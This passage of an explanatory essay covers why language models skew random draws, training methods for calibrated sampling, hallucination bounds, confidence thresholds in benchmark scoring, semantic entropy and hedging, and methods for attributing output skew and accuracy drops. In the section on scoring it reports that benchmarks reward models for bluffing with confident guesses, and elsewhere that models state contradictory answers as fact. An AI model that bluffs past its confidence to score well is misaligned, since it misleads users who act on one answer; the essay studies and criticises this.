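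Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy, verbalized sampling, which asks the model for several responses and their probabilities. On the Pew questions it came within 0.23 of the survey, practically the same as the 0.22 from asking for percentages. All three explanations predict this success, since asking for a distribution changes the task whatever made the single answers collapse. The success therefore doesn't favor Zhang and colleagues' explanation over the other two, although it is sometimes taken as support for it. The probabilities may not be essential, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as asking for all the answers.

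I don't think this evidence supports naming a single cause, but it fits a common pattern in which each training stage imitates or rewards individual answers and none checks how often the model gives them. A preference for familiar text could then help determine which answer the model favors. That would be consistent with the choice of 42, because when all numbers are equally likely, always guessing the same one is as accurate as varying the guess.

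### Newer models, reasoning and code

GPT-4o is an old model, and the base and tuned pairs are small. Jang and colleagues repeated the single-draw tests on five other models:

| Model | Favourite number from 1 to 100 | Share of calls | Average distance, single draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 0.35 |
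| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 0.47 |

GPT-5.4 spread its numbers much more widely than GPT-4o, but its distance of 0.29 is still large. When the five newer models described the targets in lists, they were all within 0.05 of every target.

Reasoning before answering doesn't solve the problem. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested several Gemini and Qwen3 models, with reasoning switched on in most of the experiments. In one test, the model played a security guard choosing which of four servers to inspect. The prompt told it to choose each with equal probability, so that an attacker who had studied its habits couldn't exploit them. If it had done so, the attacker would have succeeded 75% of the time. Over 1,024 calls, the attacker's success rate was 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro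 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, because each model almost never inspected at least one of the servers.

Without reasoning, Qwen3 did even worse, returning only 42 when asked for a number from 1 to 100. Gu and colleagues suggest that 42 is popular because it appears often in the training text. If so, part of this skew is a distribution mismatch, since people's favourite numbers aren't evenly spread. But frequency in text can't explain every preference, because the model's favourites changed when the researchers reordered a list of directions in the prompt. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that handle both pictures and text, including Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, and found that most favoured option C whatever it stood for.

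Code tools help only if the seed, the starting value from which a program computes its random numbers, changes between calls. The Gemini models usually wrote code that called a random-number function without setting a seed. The test environment appears to have started from the same state in every call, so the result kept repeating. When the prompt told the models to seed the generator, for example with the current time, Gemini 3.0 Pro sampled correctly, but Gemini 2.5 sometimes left out the line that sets the seed.

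The models did much better when the prompt supplied a random number. Given a new number between 0 and 1 for each draw, Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters produced samples that passed statistical tests for both a uniform distribution over ten digits and a normal distribution. They can turn a random number into a sample, but they need an outside source for that number.

### Training models to sample

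If training caused the problem, different training might fix it. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on requests for one random number from a named distribution.

One of the two methods gives the model the correct probabilities for each next token. Suppose the target is 12 with probability 0.2, 17 with probability 0.3 and 25 with probability 0.5, and the model writes one digit at a time. The first digit should be 1 half the time and 2 half the time. After a 1, the next digit should be 2 with probability 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 and 7 with probability 0.6. The other method trains the model on many numbers drawn from the target, which takes about ten times as many training steps.

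Both methods typically cut the sampling error by a factor of two to four, even on kinds of distribution that weren't in the training data. Some of the gain carried over to ordinary requests such as naming a city. With the first method, the share of distinct answers in 100 attempts rose from 11% to 49% for Qwen3-14B and from 6% to 40% for Gemma-3-27B, but fell for the smallest Qwen model and both Llama models.

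The training lowered performance on some tasks, most clearly arithmetic word problems. On a combined score for five general tests, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.46 to 0.33 with the first method, while Qwen3-14B rose from 0.68 to 0.72. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training on short answers without reasoning made some models reason less. On a test of open-ended writing, GPT-OSS-20B gave more distinct answers, but its score for useful variety fell from 3.8 to 2.2.

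Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, use reinforcement learning instead, with a reward that depends on the other answers in a group. If q(x) is the target probability of an answer x and p(x) is its share among the other answers, the reward is

2 × (q(x) − p(x))

For the 70/30 target, if all the other answers are A, another A gets a reward of 2 × (0.7 − 1) = −0.6 and a B gets 2 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.6. Once the other answers are 70% A and 30% B, both rewards are zero. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to collapse a model onto one answer, and whether it does depends on what the reward measures.

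Training a model with only 1.5 billion parameters made its draws more accurate. It removed 80% to 92% of the error beyond what chance would produce on new prompts that stated how a country's people had answered an opinion question, or what an urn contained, but only 36% on unfamiliar mathematical distributions. The model's score on a standard test of general knowledge fell by 2.1 points. Verbalized sampling helped little because the probabilities the model wrote down were as inaccurate as its draws, even though it could usually name the distribution correctly. A small model may thus be able to identify a distribution without being able to describe it in full.

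Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge that when someone can write the distribution down, a random number generator is exact and uses less compute. Training is more useful for requests like "name a random city", where the prompt doesn't include the probabilities and listing every possible answer first would be tedious.

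## When to read an output as a claim and when as a sample

A language model may answer a request for a random city and a request for a person's date of birth in the same way, by drawing each token from a distribution, even though any real city will do and only one date is right. If the date is false, we can treat it as a claim and call it an error, or treat it as a sample and call it a fair draw from a distribution that includes some false dates. If we treat it as a sample, a single output gives us almost nothing to judge.

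### Why a calibrated model produces falsehoods

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) considers a model trained on error-free text. One example is a post about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at a particular restaurant. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working correctly. But a program that writes whole posts like this will mostly write false ones, because no rule determines who ate what, and there are far more false combinations than true ones. These plausible falsehoods are called hallucinations.

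The argument depends on the share of training statements that report a fact found only once in the data. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, this share is close to the probability that the next true statement will be absent from the data. If half of the lunch posts in the training set report a fact that appears nowhere else in it, about half of future posts will report facts that are not in the training set. A model that only repeated its training posts would be miscalibrated, because it would give them a total probability of 1 when they will make up only about half of future posts. To be calibrated, it has to move about half of its probability to posts outside the training set, and it has no way to determine which of those are true.

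The exact result holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for any δ we choose:

hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 3e^(−s) / δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n)

Here M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training documents n. C is the model's miscalibration, and e^(−s) is an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to false ones. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is trained on a million lunch posts, half of which contain a fact that appears only once. If there is one true statement for every million false ones and δ = 0.01, the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.0062, so at least 49% of the posts the model writes will be false.

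The proof assumes that each document contains at most one such fact, that the training text contains no falsehoods, that false statements far outnumber true ones, and that nothing in the training data makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. The last assumption fails when facts follow a pattern that a model can learn, such as the rules of arithmetic or the habit of someone who eats the same lunch every day. The titles of published papers usually appear in many places, so M is small for them, and the theorem does not explain why a model would invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may do so for other reasons, such as limited capacity.

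The false posts are draws from the model's approximation of the source of its training data. That approximation is imperfect because the data are finite. The source contained no falsehoods, so a model that had recovered it exactly would never write a false post. Still, a large collection of false posts could be accurate in other ways. If tuna sandwiches make up 3% of both real and invented lunches, a caterer could plan a menu from 10,000 invented posts. But a single invented post would be unreliable evidence of what a particular person ate on Tuesday.

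### Generating answers and checking them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend this result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". They compare generating a valid answer with the seemingly easier job of checking one. In their checking test, half of the items are genuine training examples and half are random errors, and a classifier has to label each as valid or not. Any language model can take the test. It accepts an item if it gives that item a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. They prove that

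generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − C

where V is the number of valid answers. C is again a measure of miscalibration, this time the gap between how much of the model's output and how much of the real text lies above the threshold.

The factor of two arises because errors make up half the test. Each of the E possible errors has a weight of 1/(2E) in the test, but the model wrongly accepts an error only if it generates it with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice that weight. Valid answers that the model wrongly rejects also count double. They have half their usual weight in the test, and if the model is calibrated, the probability it fails to give them must go to other outputs below the threshold, nearly all of which are errors.

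A question about a birthday has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio of valid to wrong replies, V/E, is about 0.005. A calibrated model that misclassifies 10% of the items in the checking test will therefore give a wrong date at least 19% of the time. When the facts follow no pattern, the theorem implies the earlier bound. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

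Hallucination is not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text. A developer who wants only true answers has to give up some calibration.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Later training moves models away from the distribution of text, so Kalai and colleagues need another explanation for the false answers that remain, and they blame the way tests are scored. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers simply as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess can then gain a point but can't lose one, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when unsure.

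Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of an answer with probability p of being right is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A guess with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, compared with +0.6 under plain accuracy.

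| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | 60% guess | 80% guess | 95% guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain accuracy) | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

The model should reply "I don't know" whenever the expected score for answering is negative. A model that does this correctly at every threshold has what Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. Testers can check for it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model for a probability. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt the thresholds, because a few specialised hallucination tests would have little influence while the main benchmarks reward bluffing.

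The scoring also changes what a reader can infer from an answer. If a model aims only for accuracy, the birthday it gives is just the date it assigns the highest probability. If it follows a 75% confidence threshold, the same date is at least 75% likely to be right. The training data and learned probabilities can be identical in both cases, so the difference comes from task framing. The scheme is crude, as Kalai and colleagues admit, because it penalizes a date that is wrong by a day as much as one that is wrong by six months.

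### Whether generation probability is confidence

The work on hallucination treats the probability of generating a statement as something that ought to be calibrated. Wagner and Abend think this is a mistake when a model answers questions. Their argument has five steps:

1. The confidence of an answer is the probability that the answer is correct.
2. A model that answers a question is doing prediction, so people judge it by the quality of the answer it returns.
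3. As the coin example showed, a predictor is most accurate if it always gives its likeliest answer.
4. A perfect predictor therefore generates that answer with probability 1, even if the answer has only a 60% chance of being correct.
5. So the probability of generating an answer isn't its confidence, and a gap between the two isn't a failure of calibration.

They argue separately that when a model merely continues a text, the probability of a sentence reflects how often people write it. This matches how often the event happens only if writers are well informed and report faithfully. That easily fails, since people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. In both cases they recommend asking the model to state a probability. They concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but they think better training can fix this, whereas the probability of generating an answer is trained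 toward the wrong target.

The argument works for a perfect predictor, but real models are imperfect. Wagner and Abend note that developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its original distribution, so some of the original spread survives. Their argument shows that generation probability need not equal confidence, but one may still be evidence of the other.

They also criticise Kalai and Vempala for assuming that calibration is appropriate when a model generates text. This seems a little unfair, because Kalai and Vempala distinguish between what we want from prediction and what we want from generation, and expect later training to reduce hallucination while making the model less calibrated. Their theorem describes the hallucination that results from calibration without recommending that models stay calibrated.

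### Agreement among repeated answers

Asking a model the same question several times helps, so generation probability must carry some information about correctness. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) look for what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, because an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

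Their method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. If all ten answers name the same variant, the entropy is 0. If nine agree and one doesn't, it is 0.33, and if they split evenly between two variants, it is 0.69. According to a review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, this measure detected errors consistently better than confidence computed from individual tokens, and declining to answer when the entropy was high raised overall accuracy.

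The method can't detect a mistake that the model repeats every time. Farquhar himself made this point in a University of Oxford press release (2024). *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones. The measure ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifiers that use the model's internal states reached 77% to 92%. The test sampled only five answers per question at a temperature of 0.7, which limited how much disagreement could appear, but sampling more answers wouldn't reveal a misconception that the model always repeats.

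This evidence is compatible with Wagner and Abend's argument. Semantic entropy works because models are imperfect predictors. A model that always returned its best guess would have an entropy of zero on every question, and we could learn nothing from its agreement with itself. The type of model therefore matters. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models that answer briefly are often right about 70% of the time when 70% of their answers agree. After further training, agreement may still help rank answers by reliability, but we can't assume that 70% agreement means a 70% chance of being right.

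Developers can apparently also train a model so that agreement among its answers serves as a measure of confidence. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) compares a base model, a version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and a version whose reward also took account of what its answers meant. The researchers measured agreement in four ways that they hadn't used in training. The third version had the best average result in 23 of 24 comparisons, which covered both calibration and the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. In the one exception, its calibration error was 0.031, slightly above the base model's 0.029.

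Asking a model for a number isn't always better, either. Wagner and Abend cite a 2023 study in which stated probabilities were better calibrated than generation probabilities. But *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) found that generation probabilities, once grouped by meaning and then calibrated, gave higher accuracy and a lower Brier score than stated probabilities on the same professional texts. The raw uncertainty over words had almost no correlation with the uncertainty the researchers wanted to measure, as Wagner and Abend would predict. Generation probabilities seem to be useful evidence about confidence only after someone has checked them against known answers.

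### The dispute over hedging

If we can't simply read confidence off a model's probabilities, it is hard to say when the model ought to hedge. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, tried to measure whether models hedge when they should. They scored each answer for decisiveness, meaning the probability a reader would infer from the wording alone. "March 22, 1958" is very decisive, while "I think it was March 22, 1958, but I'm not sure" is less so. For confidence, they sampled 20 more answers to the same question and took the share that didn't contradict the original. Then, for an answer with a single statement,

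faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

If 8 of the 20 new answers give a different date, the confidence is 0.6. The unhedged answer has a decisiveness of 1, so its faithfulness is 0.6. An answer whose hedge suggests a 60% chance has a faithfulness of 1.

One study tested five GPT and Gemini models from 2023 and 2024 on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged. The study scored how well hedging matched a model's confidence, giving every level of confidence equal weight. A model that never hedges should score about 0.5, and these scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling them to hedge when uncertain helped only a little, with or without examples. Of the 20 results from these two prompts, only two were above 0.6, and the best, 0.70, came from the prompt without examples. The models often hedged answers that they repeated consistently and didn't hedge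 answers that varied.

Wagner and Abend reply that the gap is unsurprising and doesn't justify the conclusion. A model that answers flatly and one that hedges should both give the same date every time, provided neither has a better candidate. The measure is defective because it treats this agreement as confidence. If a model always returns its best guess, all 20 new answers agree and the measured confidence is 1. A flat answer then gets a perfect score even if the date has only a 60% chance of being right, while an accurate hedge scores 0.6.

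However, the models that Yona and colleagues tested contradicted themselves without hedging. If a chatbot states as fact that someone was born in March, and the next day that the same person was born in July, at least one answer is false. We can see that the wording was too strong without a theory of generation probability. The exact scores depend on treating agreement between answers as confidence, which Wagner and Abend are right to question, but their objection doesn't undermine the finding that models state inconsistent answers as fact. A fairer test of hedging would check how often answers with a given wording are correct. Yona and colleagues deliberately measured whether the wording matched the model's own uncertainty instead.

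### The flat-Earth case

Wagner and Abend's clearest example is the question "Is Earth flat or round?" Using a 2022 survey of American adults, they imagine a model that answers "round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10% of the time and "not sure" 10% of the time. They compare it with a model that always says that most people believe the Earth is round, that the scientific evidence supports them, and that a minority believes it is flat.

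The first model's answers are excellent as a set of samples. A researcher who wants 1,000 simulated survey replies should get about 100 that say the Earth is flat, and a model that never produced one would be skewed. But if a million people ask a chatbot that answers this way because they want to know the truth, about 100,000 of them will get a false answer. Each person sees only one answer, so it doesn't help them that the full set is representative.

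Wagner and Abend raise two objections to sampling here. The first is that it hides the disagreement it is supposed to represent, because each person hears only one opinion. They think this holds even when every opinion is legitimate, and questions about values with no agreed answer seem to support their view. The second is that the share of people who believe something isn't the probability that it is true. Popular misconceptions can make the share too high, but it can also be too low. If 101 people judge a question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, although on average only 60% of them support the correct answer.

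The single answer also has a problem, because it mainly reports what people believe when the question was about the planet. Someone who asks about the shape of the Earth should hear that it is round. Reporting how opinion divides is the right reply to "What do Americans think about the shape of the Earth?", where the 10% is part of the correct answer. Wagner and Abend partly agree, arguing that a model with access to the evidence shouldn't give a flat Earth a 10% probability.

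### Long answers with stated confidence

A biography or a medical note may contain dozens of statements, some much more certain than others, so no single threshold or hedge suits them all. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. If a doctor reads a note and concludes that a patient has a 60% chance of having condition A, then 60% of such patients should have it.

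"Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations" describes training Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two stages. In the first, another language model merged many sampled paragraphs on the same subject into one, giving each statement a confidence based on how many paragraphs contained it. Llama 2 7B then learned to write such merged paragraphs itself. In the second stage, a reader program used each new paragraph to answer a question, and the model's reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer. This reward is log loss with the sign reversed, a proper scoring rule, so a paragraph that exaggerates its confidence gets a lower reward on average than an accurate one.

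The trained model was much better calibrated than versions of Llama 2 that Band and colleagues had trained only to be factual, and at least about as accurate. This held for human and simulated readers on trivia questions, and for simulated readers on scientific and biomedical questions. It also held for biographies, which weren't part of the training. In one biography, the model gave 75% confidence that an engineer had been a chief designer for teams such as Ferrari and McLaren. Its accuracy on biographies may have come partly from making more statements that were imprecise but correct. Band and colleagues told the readers to ignore what they already knew, so the results apply mainly to people who rely heavily on the model.

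The first stage treats agreement among samples as confidence, which Wagner and Abend reject, but it was a useful starting point. The second stage uses known answers to correct these confidence estimates, rewarding explicit probabilities for matching the truth, as Wagner and Abend recommend. Adding it improved both calibration and accuracy over the first stage alone.

### Whether chatbots assert anything

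Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot can make a claim in the full sense. On accounts that follow Paul Grice, someone who asserts something intends an audience to believe it. If chatbots have no intentions, their sentences only look like assertions. Some critics go further and call chatbot output bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech produced without concern for whether it is true.

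Others define assertion by its social role. To assert something is to take responsibility for its truth, defend it when challenged and withdraw it if it proves wrong. A chatbot can produce a defence or a retraction, but it isn't clear that anyone can hold it responsible. Perhaps the company behind the chatbot makes the assertion, much as a railway company does through a recorded announcement, but nobody at the company has approved, or even seen, the chatbot's sentence. One could also regard the whole exchange as make-believe, in which the user goes along with the appearance of a conversation.

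The technical papers mostly avoid this dispute. Wagner and Abend describe text as the work of an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions, but they use this description to work out which probabilities an ideal model would have, which doesn't require a chatbot to have beliefs. We can also decide whether to read an output as a claim or as a sample without settling the dispute. A thermometer asserts nothing, but if it shows 40°C for a patient whose temperature is 37°C, it is wrong, because people use thermometers to measure temperature. The philosophical question matters more for deciding who should answer for a false statement than for deciding whether the statement is an error.

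### Conditions for each reading

Four features of a situation help to decide how to read an output.

| | Read it as a claim | Read it as a sample |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Asks what is true or best | Asks for varied examples, a continuation or simulated people |
| Scoring | Marks each answer for correctness | Compares many answers with a distribution |
| Decision rule | Returns the likeliest answer, or none below a threshold | Draws at random, without sharpening |
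| Reliance | The user acts on one answer | The user counts or compares many answers |

When these features conflict, the request and the user's reliance on the answer determine the standard an output has to meet. The scoring and the decision rule determine how likely it is to meet that standard. Someone who asks about the shape of the Earth wants a fact and will act on one answer, so "flat" is an error even if the model samples answers in exact proportion to public opinion. In a simulated survey, a reply that calls the Earth flat is not an error, but a model that gives every simulated person the most common opinion has failed, even if that opinion is true.

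When a request could call for either a claim or a sample, as "name a surgeon" could, the chatbot has to ask which the user wants or make clear which it is giving.

Calibration makes an output more useful under either reading, but it doesn't determine which reading is right. Readers can use it to judge how far to trust a claim, and a stricter form of it means that samples show outcomes in the right proportions on average. Suppose a model gives a set of symptoms a 90% probability of coming from a common illness and a 10% probability of coming from a rare one, and both figures are exactly right. A teacher who wants 100 practice cases should get random draws, about ten of them with the rare illness. A doctor with one patient should get both probabilities, because the doctor may need to test for the rare illness. A random draw would name only one illness, and one time in ten it would be the rare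 one. The most likely answer would be right more often, but it would never mention the rare illness. The model is equally well calibrated in all these cases, so the right output depends on what the user needs.

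## How to tell the two causes apart in practice

Suppose the teacher asks the model for 100 practice cases and all 100 have the common illness. The set is wrong, but you can't tell why from the cases alone. The model may have learned from records without rare cases, or it may have learned the right proportions and given its best guess 100 times. Six checks can often tell these causes apart. Their order matters because each check relies on the ones before it.

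### Six checks

The first step is to name the baseline and, where possible, measure the outputs against both the training data and the population in which the model is used. Outputs that match the data but not the population point to distribution mismatch. Outputs that depart from the data could have any of the three causes, so more tests are needed. If people label the training pictures and a program labels the outputs, a difference between the labellers will look like a skew in the model.

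Next, researchers can keep only the training examples whose inputs resemble those people now use, and measure the gap again. If it shrinks, part of it came from mismatched inputs, as in the matched-caption study of Stable Diffusion. If the match is good and the gap doesn't shrink, framing and imperfect learning become more likely causes. But researchers can match only on what they have recorded, and *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) found that recorded differences explained little of the variation between original studies and their repeats in two replication projects. A match can also go out of date. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026), language models trained on earlier prompts did worse against models trained on current ones as the months passed.

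The third check is to read the model's probabilities before any decision rule acts on them. For a classifier, this means averaging its scores. For a language model, it means adding up the probabilities of all the wordings of each answer. An image generator gives no probability for "woman", so the nearest substitute is to generate many pictures with guidance off and many sampling steps, then count how many show women. Probabilities that differ from the matched training share point to imperfect learning. If they equal that share and the outputs don't, the decision rule is responsible. Instruction tuning complicates this check because it can sharpen the probabilities themselves. A skew caused by training for best answers then looks like imperfect learning, unless the developer has also released the base model for comparison.

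The next test is to vary the rule, by changing the temperature, threshold or guidance, while keeping the model and prompts fixed. If the skew changes, it comes at least partly from framing; otherwise it is already in the probabilities. Some settings have too little effect to reveal anything, though. When told to give a 70/30 split, GPT-4o would still have favoured A over B by about 1,600 to 1 at the highest temperature its software allows.

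With a language model, one can also ask for the distribution in percentages and compare it with the model's draws. If the percentages are right but the draws are lopsided, the output format is causing the skew. If both are wrong in the same direction, the likely cause is the data or the learning. The percentages are weak evidence if the prompt contained them or the model memorised a published survey. Unreadable answers can also distort the comparison. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) separates readability from quality by writing a score as the share of answers in a readable format times the quality of those answers. If the readable share rises from 50% to 90% while quality stays at 0.6, the score rises from 0.30 to 0.54 because of formatting alone.

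Finally, check calibration twice, on held-out data like the training data and then on labelled data from use:

| Training-like data | Data from use | Likely cause of the skew |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | Calibrated | Task framing |
| Calibrated | Not calibrated | Distribution mismatch |
| Not calibrated | Either | Imperfect learning, or sharpening in later training |

This table assumes distribution calibration within each relevant group and labels that record what people care about. The program that ranked patients by future cost could pass both tests and still choose the wrong patients.

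### A worked decomposition

Suppose these checks on an invented image generator give the following shares of women for the prompt "surgeon":

| Where we measure | Women | Drop | Cause of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training captions that mention surgeons | 30% | | |
| Captions that resemble the prompt | 20% | 10 points | Distribution mismatch |
| The model's probabilities | 18% | 2 points | Imperfect learning |
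| Outputs at temperature 0.5 | 4.6% | 13.4 points | Task framing |

The last share is 0.18² / (0.18² + 0.82²), or about 4.6%. The temperature accounts for a little over half of the total drop of 25.4 points. The 2 points for imperfect learning are the least certain. With 1,000 matched captions and 1,000 pictures, the difference between 20% and 18% has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 3,000 of each.

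A subtler problem is that the other figures depend on the order in which we apply the causes. A temperature of 0.5 lowers 18% to 4.6%, a drop of 13.4 points. Applied to the original 30%, it gives 15.5%, a drop of 14.5 points, which leaves 10.9 points instead of 12 for the mismatch and the faulty learning. Both calculations are correct, and both add up to 25.4 points.

*Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) describes the same problem in forecasts of financial losses, where analysts replace one component at a time. A common solution is the Shapley value, which averages each cause's contribution over every possible order of replacement. Here, the Shapley value is 13.9 points for the temperature and 11.5 for the other two causes together.

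The average can hide a large difference between the two orders. Under a best-guess rule, the generator would show no women. If we apply the data and learning faults first, they lower the share of women by 12 points and the rule lowers it by another 18. If we apply the rule first, it lowers the share by all 30 points and the other faults have no further effect. The Shapley values are 24 for the rule and 6 for the other faults, which match neither order. The effect of each change on its own is more useful to a developer choosing a repair. In the temperature example, switching to random draws alone would raise the share of women from 4.6% to 18%, while repairing only the data and the learning would raise it to 15.5%.

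### Dividing a fall in accuracy

When a model becomes less accurate in a new setting, researchers can divide the fall between changed inputs and a changed relation between inputs and labels. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, do this by comparing the two settings on the inputs they share. Let R_P(x) be the model's average loss on input x in training and R_Q(x) its average loss on that input in use. They define a shared distribution of inputs,

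s(x) ∝ p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

which gives most weight to inputs common in both settings. Writing E_S for an average over this distribution, and E_P and E_Q for averages over the training and use inputs, the rise in loss is

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The first and last brackets change only the inputs, and the middle one changes only the relation.

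For example, 80% of the training patients might be young, compared with 40% of the patients at a clinic like the earlier one. The model's error rate for young patients is 10% in both settings, but its error rate for old patients rises from 30% in training to 40% at the clinic. The shared distribution is 64% young and 36% old.

| Patients | Error rates from | Average error | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
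| Training mix | Training | 14.0% | |
| Shared mix | Training | 17.2% | 3.2 points |
| Shared mix | Clinic | 20.8% | 3.6 points |
| Clinic mix | Clinic | 28.0% | 7.2 points |

The changed mix of patients therefore accounts for 10.4 of the 14 points, and the changed relation accounts for 3.6. Without the shared mix, this split would also depend on the order of the changes. Changing the patients first would assign 6 points to the relation, and changing the relation first would assign it 2.

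Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict who has a job. They deliberately left out people's education, which affects employment and differs between West Virginia and Maryland. The model's accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. The changed relation between inputs and employment accounted for 6.29 points of the fall, and the two input terms for only 0.78 and 1.35. When they added education and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The missing variable had changed the relation, as the contrast dose did in the CT scans. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), such changes in the relation are common in tabular data, whereas changed inputs are more common in images.

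The method needs labelled examples from both settings and inputs that overlap. It works for average losses but not for worst-group accuracy. It also depends on which variables count as inputs. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) shows that the data alone can't always identify the cause. In its example, the same fall in performance can arise because x changed and x affects y, or because y changed and y affects x. The paper uses Shapley values to avoid favouring one order of the changes, but someone still has to supply a causal diagram.

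Later methods identify which variables or groups of people account for a drop in performance. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital and does worse on those with heart failure. Retraining may help if some diagnoses are more common because these patients are sicker, but if doctors merely record them differently, it may be better to change the record-keeping. The paper's method estimates each variable's importance without a full causal diagram. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) searches for subgroups with large drops in performance, which an overall average can hide.

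None of these methods detects task framing when it is the only cause of skew. When the training data match the data in use, the program that always answers "man" is equally accurate on both, so there is no drop in accuracy to divide.

The effect of task framing can be mistaken for a changed relation between inputs and outputs. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) apply a similar division to consumers simulated by language models. A panel may contain the wrong people (wrong WHO) or give the wrong answers for the right people (wrong WHAT). Suppose 60% of young shoppers would buy a product, and a model that has learned this exactly answers "yes" for every young shopper. The division would assign the 40-point error to wrong WHAT, although the model learned the relation correctly and the error comes only from the decision rule. Checking the model's probabilities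 first would prevent this mistake.

### The ImageNet replication

Matching two datasets, even carefully, can create the difference it was meant to remove. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet by repeating the original procedure. They gathered pictures from the same website and asked at least ten paid workers whether each one showed the named object. They then chose new pictures to match the original set on selection frequency, which is the share of workers who said yes to a picture.

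Classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new pictures. With 10,000 of them, chance could explain only about one point. Two less strictly matched sets, drawn from the same pool, gave very different results:

| New test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Every picture at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
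| Highest frequencies for each object | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The original pictures averaged 0.71, so the matched set seemed, if anything, slightly easier. Recht and colleagues doubted that developers had tuned their models too closely to the old test set, because the models' ranking hardly changed and the better models lost less accuracy. They concluded that the new pictures were probably a little harder in some way they had not matched for.

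Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to the matching itself. Ratings from ten workers give only a rough estimate of how many people would accept a picture. The original pictures had already passed a quality filter, but the new candidates came from a pool with many poor ones, so a high score in that pool was more often due to luck.

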